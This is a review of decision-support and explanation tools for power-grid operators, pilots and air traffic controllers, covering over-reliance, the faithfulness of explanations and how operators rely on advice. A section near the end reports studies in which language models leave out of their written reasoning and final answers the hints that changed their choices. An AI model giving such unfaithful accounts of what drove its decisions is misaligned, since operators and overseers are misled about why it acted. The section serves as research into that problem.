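In its first deployment, GridOptions gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, based on an analysis of past days and to be updated perhaps once a month after discussion with operators. Each day the tool calculated only how these plans would perform. Viebahn and colleagues report that new daily lists took too long to compute and risked overloading operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it. The fixed plans suit each day's conditions somewhat less well, but operators already understand them.

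Viebahn and colleagues found that relatively simple plans could often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. They also reported a significant improvement over the plans operators often consider, but gave no figures for that comparison.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), all eight of the tool's users worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. Average trust was a moderate 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated usability, at 92 out of 100, and workload, at 0. The researchers had picked two of those three because they had done especially well on the tasks, so the usability and workload ratings are probably too favorable.

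The evaluation shows that operators can navigate the table, but not whether it helps them choose better plans. It included no stressful situations or poor suggestions. TenneT staff led both papers. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, finds that across the field such tools remain confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

### Pilots choosing where to land

The most direct comparison of recommendations with another kind of support comes from aviation. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots to fly a simulator and decide where to land when they could not reach their destination. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet display, with eight pilots per version:

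- The plain version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel.
- The recommendation version also ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended.
- The continuous version recommended nothing, but highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, starting before anything had gone wrong.
- The combined version gave highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

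All pilots faced three scenarios: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack over the sea and the closure of their destination, Hamburg. In the Hamburg scenario, the software recommended Hanover but did not account for the many other flights that would divert there too. Zhang and colleagues counted any pilot who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as over-reliant.

| Version | Over-reliant pilots (Hamburg closure) | Average time saved compared with the plain version (engine failure) |
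| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 | 85 s |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 99 s |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 119 s |

Only the recommendation version produced significantly more over-reliance than the plain one (p = 0.02). The result supports Miller's worry about fixation, but it doesn't establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because a difference of six against four could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

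The highlights could also mislead. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, which the software marked in red. Pilots with the plain version dismissed the wet runways with a short comment or didn't mention them. Many of those who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe, and one said the marks were why they had looked at Hanover. The software had not recommended Hanover to this pilot, but its designers had chosen what to mark as a problem.

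Pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with continuous support. In the engine failure, they decided faster with all three AI versions than with the plain one, although the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone (p = 0.066), and the three did not differ significantly from one another. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this was not significant at the usual 5% level either (p = 0.073). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight as the place to divert to in an emergency, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry and decision times were similar.

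Of the 32 pilots, seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of the information. Seventeen wanted to know what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, but only four asked how it weighted its criteria. This suggests that pilots worry more about missing information than about hidden weights. They may also have asked less about weights because they could see and edit the criteria.

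### Letting the operator set the trade-off

Instead of choosing from a list, an operator can set the trade-off directly and see which plan results. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, built such a control for a simulated power grid. A setting called α determines how strongly the software prefers switching to redispatch, which means changing the output of power stations. At 0 it uses only redispatch, and at 1 only switching. They tested five settings on about 245 days with overloads:

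| α | Overload remaining (% of overload with no action) | Switching (% of amount at α = 1) | Redispatch (% of amount at α = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 3 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 57 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 85 | 3 |
| 1 | 5.20 | 100 | 0 |

Equal steps on the control's scale don't have equal effects. Moving it from 0 to 0.25 changes very little, while moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 eliminates about three quarters of the redispatch. In the two-aircraft example, an air traffic controller with a similar slider for the weight on safety would see no change between 25,000 and 400,000, because B is the best resolution throughout that range.

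The last step, moving α from 0.75 to 1, is more worrying because it avoids the remaining 3% of redispatch but leaves 14 times as much overload. The setting is meant to balance money against switching, but at that end it also affects safety. Operators therefore need to see the results at several settings before they choose one. Fuxjäger and colleagues likewise suggest generating multiple plans for the same day and comparing them. Constraining the remaining overload would be another safeguard.

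Letting grid operators control α seems reasonable as long as every available setting keeps the grid secure. A slider that let air traffic controllers trade collision risk against delay would be harder to defend, since controllers in neighbouring sectors could apply different safety standards to the same flight. Operators can also change a plan directly and have the software optimise the rest.

### A separate adviser for each concern

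Software can also present the competing considerations and leave the operator to combine them. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) presents a system designed for people who supervise groups of drones in emergencies. When conditions change, such as when the wind picks up, a language model selects the relevant advisory roles from safety, ethics and regulation. It then writes advice in each selected role, based on material such as military safety standards, data protection law and American drone rules, and summarises the advice for the operator.

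In one test scenario, the ethics role advised turning the cameras off to protect privacy, while the regulation role advised continuing to record to provide evidence of compliance. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang count it as a strength that the operator can learn of both concerns, although a final summary that is too short could still obscure the disagreement.

Knowing that two concerns conflict doesn't tell the operator how much is at stake on each side. None of the three roles represents efficiency either, though the designers mention a mission effectiveness role as a possible addition. In the two-aircraft example, a safety adviser would favour C and an efficiency adviser would favour A. Neither would propose B, the best resolution over a wide range of weights, because it is a compromise that neither ranks first. A list of Pareto-optimal options would include B.

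Hernandez and Cleland-Huang developed the system using 15 scenarios and evaluated it on only three new ones. They have not yet tested it with operators and say they can't claim that it is useful to operators.

### When there are only seconds to act

Suppose the controller notices the conflict late, with the two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each. The gap between them shrinks by a nautical mile every four seconds. If the controller spends 20 seconds comparing A, B, C and D, the aircraft will be 5 nautical miles closer, a distance equal to the minimum separation. The figures in the table will also be out of date, since a turn that was safe 20 seconds earlier may no longer be safe.

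The grid assistant that Fuxjäger and colleagues built can already produce a ranked list of actions in under three seconds, but the operator still has to read it, and faster software can't shorten that step. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) argues that in medical emergencies, recommendations can reduce staff's control, while software that brings the information together may help them decide without that loss. This may work when staff have a few minutes, but not when reading the information takes all the time available.

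Under enough time pressure, operators treat the top option in a list as a recommendation. In the medical emergency that Zhang and colleagues simulated, pilots with AI support tended to consider only the first airport. In the continuous version, the software sorted airports by flying time unless the pilot changed the order, so the default order acted much like a recommendation. If the resolutions for the two aircraft appeared in order of delay, a hurried controller would probably choose A, the riskiest.

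When controllers have only seconds to act, the system should give one instruction, chosen by a rule that the organisation has agreed in advance and taught them. The rule can give safety much more weight than usual, because a few minutes of delay matter little in a rare situation. Controllers can examine the alternatives in training, when they have time to disagree with the rule.

Operators can also do some of the comparison before an emergency, as the pilots who had picked Casablanca did. This works only if the emergency resembles what they prepared for. In the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before they chose an airport. By then the aircraft had moved far enough that they had to look at the options again.

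## Whether an explanation reports what decided the recommendation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the recommendation. If a controller reads that the system recommended B over C because B is 90 seconds faster, the controller learns something about the system only if that is why it recommended B. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, and from factual accuracy, such as whether B is 90 seconds faster.

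Suppose the software estimated B's risk at 3 in 10,000, but the true risk is 10 in 10,000 because one of the aircraft turns more slowly than the software assumes. An explanation that gives the risk as 3 in 10,000 is faithful, because the software used that figure in its decision. The recommendation is still wrong, because B's score should have been 160 and D, at 140, would have been better. Now suppose the explanation adds that B keeps both aircraft clear of a storm. This may be true, and most controllers would find it a sensible reason. But if the software has no weather data, the storm did not affect its choice, and the explanation is unfaithful.

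Experienced operators can often spot a system's mistake when its explanation accurately shows what the system used. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two experimental agents handle simulated traffic. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant. One agent, Hawk, marked a slower aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers noticed that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and judged Hawk overly cautious. They could find the error because the display showed what Hawk had used. But they couldn't tell why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation.

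Unfaithful explanations are harder to catch, because if B really does avoid the storm, everything on the controller's radar supports the false reason. Favourable ratings don't show that an explanation is faithful either. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) found that heat maps made people more willing to use a system, but an invented explanation might do the same. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that give testable evidence from stories that only rationalise an outcome. The right test depends on where the explanation comes from.

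### Figures the optimiser used

When software chooses B by calculating four scores, an explanation can display the numbers that went into them, which makes it faithful by construction. Contrastive templates and tables of options can work this way, and reward decomposition can likewise give an exact account of a learning agent's own estimates.

An assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain shows a limit of this guarantee. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that orders arrivals and departures so that the last aircraft finishes with the runway as early as possible. Fixed rules then fill in a short text with each aircraft's expected runway time. The text matches the optimiser's result exactly, but the optimiser relies on arrival times that a separate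 machine-learning model estimates. If those estimates are two minutes out, the explanation can be wrong too.

The text is also faithful, but it gives little reason for the recommendation. An aircraft's runway time is a result of the chosen order, so the controller can't learn from it that moving the aircraft up one place would make the last aircraft finish later.

The simplest test is to recompute the recommendation from what the operator can see. Suppose the software adds a hidden 60-point penalty to B because it turns both aircraft. B then scores 150, and the system recommends D. An engineer who calculates the scores from the displayed delays, risks and weight will get B, and will know that the display omits something.

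### Charts fitted afterwards

Many models have no such figures to display. A neural network, for example, turns inputs such as speed and time of day into a predicted delay through thousands of small calculations, none of which corresponds to a reason. Feature-importance methods estimate afterwards how much each input contributed to the prediction. Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues apply one such method, SHAP, to models intended to help controllers.

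SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Suppose a model predicts a take-off delay of 10 minutes for a typical flight, 16 if the incoming aircraft is late, 12 if there is a storm, and 30 if both happen. Adding the late aircraft first accounts for 6 minutes, and the storm then adds 14. In the opposite order, the storm adds 2 and the late aircraft 18. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns 12 minutes to the late aircraft and 8 to the storm. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so software usually tries only a sample. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) used 400 combinations per prediction.

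Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model's behaviour near that case.

SHAP's contributions are designed to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which is 20 minutes in this example. LIME offers only an approximation. In a test on air traffic delays, *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush* (2023) found that SHAP reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly, while LIME was off by an average of 8.62 minutes, nearly as much as the model's own average error of 9.22 minutes in predicting the delays.

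A correct total doesn't show that the parts are right, since 12 and 8 add up to 20, but so do 2 and 18. When the same paper compared the importance of individual inputs with a benchmark, SHAP no longer had the same advantage. The benchmark was a more transparent model that predicts delays from similar past flights. That model may use the inputs differently from the original, so the comparison can't show whether SHAP misdescribed the original model.

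Even correct contributions show only what a model relies on. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026) points out that they don't show what causes delays. They also can't show the weight on safety unless it is one of the model's inputs. In the two-aircraft example, the weight is a fixed number inside the software, so a chart could faithfully rank the influence of the aircraft's speeds, headings and positions without revealing that a loss of separation counts as 100,000 seconds of delay.

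Mehmeti and colleagues try to infer an agent's priorities from a related chart. They simulated an aircraft that has to avoid a no-fly zone and calculated how much a slight change in each input would change the highest Q-value. The zone's coordinates mattered most as the aircraft passed it, and the distance to the target mattered most near the end. They interpret this as the agent balancing safety and efficiency.

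I don't think the charts establish what decided the recommendation. The zone never moves in the simulation, so the agent couldn't learn how its score should change with the zone's position, and its sensitivity to those coordinates may be partly accidental. An input can also raise or lower the value of every possible turn equally, which produces a tall bar without affecting the choice. A better test would be to move the zone and see whether the agent flies around the new position. Mehmeti and colleagues report no tests with controllers.

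Attention scores have a similar problem. These numbers control how strongly a neural network combines information about one aircraft with information about another. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (Chai, Yoon and Lee, 2025) used them to highlight influential aircraft near Incheon airport in South Korea. When a controller gave an aircraft a shortcut that put it ahead of another in the landing order, its score rose, which seems right. But the researchers say that how to interpret the scores is an open question.

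### Simpler models that imitate the original

A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that engineers train to imitate the original. *XDQN* (2023) uses a surrogate of a flight-delay agent to list the inputs that favour delaying a flight. Engineers judge how faithful a surrogate is by how often it agrees with the original, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading.

Suppose a surrogate for the two-aircraft system has learned the rule "choose the fastest resolution with a risk of at most 5 in 10,000". The surrogate picks B, as the system does. In another conflict, one resolution has a delay of 10 seconds and a risk of 6 in 10,000, and the other has a delay of 100 seconds and a risk of 1 in 10,000. The system picks the first because its score is lower (70 against 110), but the surrogate picks the second. A controller who had read the rule would wrongly believe that the system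 has a firm limit on risk. If such conflicts make up 1% of the total, the surrogate could still agree with the system 99% of the time.

Engineers should therefore measure agreement separately for close calls and dangerous encounters. They can first test a feature-importance method on a model whose workings they know. The freight study compared its sampled SHAP values for a simple linear model with the exact values from a formula, and the differences were below 5 in a million. This confirms that the software works, but not that the method suits more complicated models.

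In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues create artificial flight-delay data and a reference model for judging SHAP and LIME. To check the reference, they delete inputs one at a time and see how the predictions change. Deletion can mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because removing only one may barely change the predictions. Even an imperfect test would improve on common practice, though. Islam and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of papers that described their applications as explainable never measured the quality of the explanations.

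### Delay charts that controllers found irrelevant

The European research project ARTIMATION showed controllers explanations of predicted take-off delays. According to Fennedy and colleagues, it compared explanations produced with SHAP, LIME and DALEX. Red bars marked factors that increased the delay, green bars marked factors that reduced it, and a blue bar showed the prediction. Controllers preferred DALEX and found it more usable, but they criticised all three for not conveying the "operational relevance" of the factors shown. CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, the project's report, mentions nine participants in the validation of the delay tool.

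The preference for DALEX is weak evidence because so few people took part. It also concerns usability, so DALEX may not have described the model any better. The shared complaint is more informative because it persisted whichever method the researchers used. A faithful chart can show only the inputs the model uses, and those may mean little to a controller. In *XDQN*, for example, one of the most influential inputs is the minute of the day when a delayed flight would take off.

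A designer could make such a chart more appealing by substituting reasons that controllers recognise, such as a busy sector. If the model doesn't use those reasons, the chart becomes more plausible but less faithful to the model. Building the model from quantities that controllers work with would be better. This could make its predictions worse, but greater transparency doesn't always reduce accuracy. The transparent delay model in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush* had an average error of 5.82 minutes, compared with 9.22 for the original.

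### Testing an explanation by changing the weight

One test works for any explanation of a trade-off. An engineer changes the weight on safety, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the recommendation and the explanation both change as they should. It is important to work out the right answers first, because almost any change can look reasonable afterwards. For the two aircraft, they are:

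| Weight (seconds per loss of separation) | Correct recommendation | What the explanation should convey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | A | B's lower risk is worth 34 s, but B takes 40 s longer |
| 100,000 | B | C's lower risk is worth 20 s, but C takes 90 s longer |
| 400,000 | B | C's lower risk is worth 80 s, but C takes 90 s longer |
| 500,000 | C | C's lower risk is worth 100 s, and C takes only 90 s longer than B |

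Raising the weight from 100,000 to 400,000 is an especially useful test, because the recommendation stays the same while C goes from a poor alternative to a close second. An explanation that doesn't change leaves out C's improvement. The template from Sukkerd and colleagues would fail this test, because its sentence about C would be the same at both weights.

If the system switches to C at 500,000 but the explanation still gives reasons for choosing B, the explanation doesn't come from the calculation. If the explanation shows a higher priority for safety but the system still recommends B, the displayed weight is probably not the one the system uses. The engineer should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the aircraft's call signs, and check that the explanation stays the same.

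The test takes more work when an agent was trained on a reward with a fixed weight, because changing the weight means training a new agent. The new agent may differ from the old one by chance, so engineers need to compare several agents at each weight. They also have to refit any surrogate model, or it will still approximate the old agent.

Passing the test doesn't show that the risk estimates are correct, or that the explanation responds properly to anything except the weight. Engineers can test other inputs in the same way. For example, if they raise B's risk above 8 in 10,000, the recommendation should change to D and the explanation should give B's higher risk as the reason.

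### Language models that describe a solver's choice

Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any recommendation. How easily anyone can check those reasons depends on whether the model chose the recommendation or only described it.

Suppose an optimiser chooses B and passes its figures to a language model, which turns them into sentences. The planning assistant that Fouilhé and colleagues tested works similarly. The sentences may not match the figures, because the language model might swap the risks of B and C, leave C out, or add the storm. But a program can compare every number in the text with the optimiser's record and flag any reason that isn't in it. Engineers can also change B's delay to 70 seconds in the record and check that the text changes too. Fixed templates, like those in Alicante, avoid most of these errors but are less flexible.

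### Language models that make the trade-off themselves

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) presents an experimental system in which a language model chooses actions to fix overloads and voltage problems in simulated power grids. It can operate switches, connect batteries or cut some customers' consumption. A solver calculates the effects, and the system reverses actions that don't work. Another component then writes a summary for people to read.

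The solver can confirm that a plan removed an overload, but it can't show why the language-model planner cut a factory's supply instead of connecting a battery. The planner must output only a list of commands. The published algorithm then writes the explanation from the final state of the grid and the actions taken, so any reason in the explanation is a reconstruction. The planner's instructions rank switching first, batteries second and cuts last, so an engineer can check whether its plans follow that order, but there is no explicit weight to display.

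Asking the planner to write out its reasoning would help only if that reasoning mentioned what influenced the recommendation. Researchers measure this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. In the cases where the hint changed the response, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

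Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. How often the models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Overall, they mentioned hints that encouraged them to agree with someone else's answer in 53.9% of cases.

An operator could easily give such a hint by accident. A controller who writes "I'm leaning towards A, what would you do?" might receive a recommendation of A with a good argument about delay and no sign that the controller's remark had decided it. The controller would then mistake the recommendation for an independent second opinion.

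A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, the part a busy operator would probably read. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the final answers may omit it because they are short. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the measurements are uncertain. And because the questions came from academic tests, the results don't show how often a grid or air traffic assistant would omit an influence.

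The type of hint can also make a large difference. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Testing an assistant only with harmful hints could therefore make its explanations look much more complete than they are.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured something closer to a trade-off explanation. They trained two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. One character, for example, was buying a flat and had randomly assigned weights for features such as ceiling height and floor area. The models saw examples of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers then used thousands of new choices by the models to estimate the weights they were using, and separately asked the models to report those weights.

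The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the estimated ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to about 0.75, even for characters the examples didn't cover. Before the models were trained on choices, their reports were little better than chance, so common human preferences alone don't explain the trained models' accuracy. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves large errors in individual weights. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model could report every weight at half its true size and still have a correlation of 1.

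Looking inside the model may eventually provide another way to check its explanations. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that models with accurate self-reports used more similar internal computations for deciding and for reporting than models with inaccurate ones. This could help when nobody knows how much weight the model actually gave each factor, but they have so far shown this difference only in a restricted setting.

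For now, engineers can compare an assistant's stated weight with its choices. Suppose it reports a weight of 100,000 seconds but accepts an extra risk of 5 in 10,000 to save 20 seconds. That choice implies a weight of at most 40,000 seconds. Many such choices would narrow the range, and the operator could then see the estimated weight instead of the stated one. It seems better to have an optimiser make the trade-off with an explicit weight where it can, and to use the language model only to describe the result.

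## Understanding, agreement and appropriate reliance among professional operators

Operators understand a recommendation if they know what it gains and gives up on each objective, and why the system chose that trade-off. They agree with it if they think it is the right thing to do. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. This can be judged only over many decisions, because an operator who accepts every recommendation is also right whenever the system is.

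Each of the three can occur without the other two. Suppose the system recommends B, and the control centre has officially set the weight at 100,000:

- The first controller reads that C would cut the risk from 3 to 1 in 10,000, and that the system values this at only 20 seconds of delay. They follow the reasoning perfectly and still choose C, because to them the same reduction is worth 100 seconds. By the centre's standard, they have rejected good advice.
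- The second controller accepts B because it is the turn they already had in mind. They don't know how the system weighs risk, or that it has underestimated B's risk so badly that D would be better. They agree with bad advice that they don't understand.
- The third controller can't follow the system's reasoning and usually prefers a different turn. But simulator training has taught them that the advice is reliable in clear weather and poor near storms. They follow it in clear weather and override it near storms, which is appropriate reliance.

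*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, a paper from the European research project MAHALO, uses imagined comments from controllers to illustrate the difference between understanding and agreement. A controller might say "It's doing a strange thing, but I understand why" or, conversely, "It's doing the right thing, but I don't understand why".

People confuse trust with reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is what the operator does. A controller who distrusts the software may still follow it when there is no time to work out an alternative.

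### Why frequent agreement proves little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Eight also recorded how often people's final answers matched the AI's, and eight recorded how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether the advice was correct. Researchers need the correct answer and the answer each person gave before seeing the advice to find out whether people can tell good advice from bad.

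Suppose a controller and a system each judge 100 conflicts that have one right and one wrong answer. Both are right in 60, only the system is right in 20, only the controller is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. The results then depend on how the controller uses the advice:

| Controller's habit | Final agreement with the system | Switches when only the system was right | Holds firm when only the controller was right | Right decisions |
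| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the advice | 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |
| Never follows the advice | 70 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 70 |
| Judges each case | 87 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 83 |

The controller who judges each case agrees with the system less often than the one who always follows it, but makes more right decisions. The third and fourth columns correspond to what researchers call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since these can't show whether the person would have recognised a mistake.

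These measures require a right answer, but in many conflicts between aircraft the best option depends on how much weight is given to safety against efficiency. Advice can still be wrong, for instance if it rests on a false estimate or if another option is better on every objective. For the remaining cases, researchers have to adopt a standard, such as the weight the control centre uses or the judgement of instructors. The existing experiments offer little guidance, because 20 of the 22 used lay participants.

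### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Conformance is how closely a recommendation matches what the operator would have done, whereas agreement is the operator's opinion of the recommendation. An earlier project called MUFASA found that the two can differ. Researchers gave 16 controllers disguised replays of their own past solutions and told them that the advice came from software. The controllers accepted these replays more often, and responded faster, than when the advice didn't match their own solutions. But they still rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 24%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project.

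Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated the reasons in their 2015 paper, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They asked 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to solve the same conflict four times, with the repeats hidden among other scenarios. Six always moved the same aircraft, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. By looser criteria, ten were consistent all four times. A replay of a controller's earlier solution can therefore differ from what that controller would do today.

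Bias against machines is another possible reason. In questionnaires, controllers rated a human adviser more favourably than automation, but only five experienced controllers took part. The benefit of conformance was also less clear in *Automation transparency and personalized decision support*, where nine trainees accepted conforming advice more often than other advice, but the difference was not significant.

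### Advice that was personal, group-based or optimised

MAHALO tested conformance and transparency together. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report on 34 controllers. They dropped two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy, who averaged 21 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, who averaged 16.5.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept the heading, alter it or, in Sweden, reject it outright. The software gave three kinds of advice:

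- Personal advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored controllers' habits. An algorithm tried to avoid a loss of separation while keeping aircraft close to their planned paths.

There were also three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, similar to the display at Maastricht. The highest level added a written explanation that included the separation the advice aimed for. Each controller saw all nine combinations on two conflicts, A and B, in which the aircraft would have met exactly if nobody had acted.

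Conformance affected how controllers responded, but not in a consistent direction. Their agreement ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, favoured different advice in different conflicts:

| Site and conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference | No overall difference |
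| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal, group | Optimised |

Controllers' changes to the advice were just as inconsistent. For conflict A, the Italian controllers altered the proposed separation by an average of 0.5 miles when the advice was optimised and 1.6 miles when it was personal. The Swedish controllers did the reverse, altering optimised advice by 2.0 miles and personal advice by 0.7.

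Part of the explanation is that "optimised" meant different things at the two sites. The designers gave the algorithm different options for how far ahead to look and how much separation to aim for, so it handled the same traffic differently. In Italy, it proposed small, early turns that left the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 miles apart. In Sweden, it acted more than a minute later and aimed for over 10 miles.

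The personal advice was also only partly tailored to each controller. Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, too few to train a reliable model, so the researchers instead built the personal models from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. A few controllers had clear habits, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

For conflict A in Italy, controllers consistently rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the "personal" advice, and the difference was significant at the lowest level of transparency. MAHALO therefore provides stronger evidence that controllers respond well to advice they recognise as their own style than that a model trained on their past choices will produce such advice.

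### Explanations that made disagreement easier

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond more favourably as transparency increased. They found no significant main effect, and responses were slightly less favourable with more transparency. They think this is because the added detail was mostly about separation.

Suppose the system proposes a turn that will leave two aircraft 6.6 miles apart. A controller who sees only the new heading has to estimate the distance, and may find the turn reasonable. If the screen also shows the distance, a controller who normally leaves 7 miles has little reason to object, but one who normally leaves 10 can see that the turn cuts their usual margin by about a third. The second controller may well respond less favourably because the explanation helped them understand the advice.

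To check this, Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the separation in the optimised advice. For conflict B in Italy, with the written explanation, the typical controller in the closer group left the proposed separation unchanged, while the typical one in the farther group changed it by 2.6 miles. In Sweden, the figures were 1.1 and 3.2 miles.

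For conflict A in Italy, the farther group agreed more with the advice than the closer group when they saw only a line. With the full explanation, the closer group agreed more, though this second difference was not significant (p = 0.094).

The pattern is plausible but far from proven. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and two conflicts at each of two sites make 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of those the closer group responded better. But the measures overlap, and the groups had only seven or nine people each. Six of those ten differences were at the highest level of transparency and three at the lowest, which is weak evidence that more detail widened the gap.

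Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help controllers make an informed decision, but that this will not necessarily increase agreement. That seems right, though the experiment can't show that the controllers' changes were improvements. Widening a gap from 6.6 miles to 10 adds some protection and probably some delay, and nobody assessed whether the protection was worth any delay.

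*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws on MAHALO and on ARTIMATION, the project whose delay charts controllers found irrelevant. It advises designers to show more information when the controller and the system differ. This fits the interviews with eight controllers, almost none of whom wanted an explanation for advice they already agreed with.

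They also conclude that advice with high conformance and low transparency brings the highest benefits, and that an effective system doesn't necessarily need transparency. This is more doubtful, because the benefits they have in mind are mainly acceptance and ease of use. If a system in the 100-conflict example copied the controller's first answer every time, the controller could accept all its advice and still be right only 70 times.

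### Displays that professionals found too slow

ARTIMATION also ran a trial on resolving conflicts, reported in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024). The 21 participants were eleven experienced professionals, mostly instructors, and ten students about to start work at a control centre.

An algorithm searched for a resolution with short routes and few instructions. Participants then saw its proposal in one of three forms:

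- A plain display showed the new routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- A heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts.
- A storyboard showed the resolution step by step, together with an alternative and the last point at which the controller could still act safely.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew their own solution and filled in a questionnaire. Both groups gave the plain display the highest average rating for understanding how the system had produced its advice. The professionals rated it 4.0 out of 5, the heat map 3.5 and the storyboard 3.2, but these differences were not significant. With both groups and both questions about understanding combined, the plain display scored significantly higher than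 the storyboard (p = 0.030).

All 11 professionals preferred the plain display, mainly because it was simple and let them decide faster. Some also warned that the heat map could hide important information on the radar. Of the ten students, six wanted to use the plain display in future, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

These results don't show that controllers are better off without reasons. The plain display resembled tools the professionals already knew, and they had little training with the others. The heat map and the storyboard also added a lot of visual material at once. The trial didn't test anything like a single line stating that B is 40 seconds slower than A but much safer, which would take far less time to read.

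The two groups also used the advice differently. Professionals tended to compare it with their own solution and assume theirs was better until the system proved otherwise. Students treated the advice as equal to their own solution, trusted it more, and more often said that a mismatch made them doubt themselves. Either habit can lead to inappropriate reliance, because professionals may reject a better solution and students may abandon a good one of their own.

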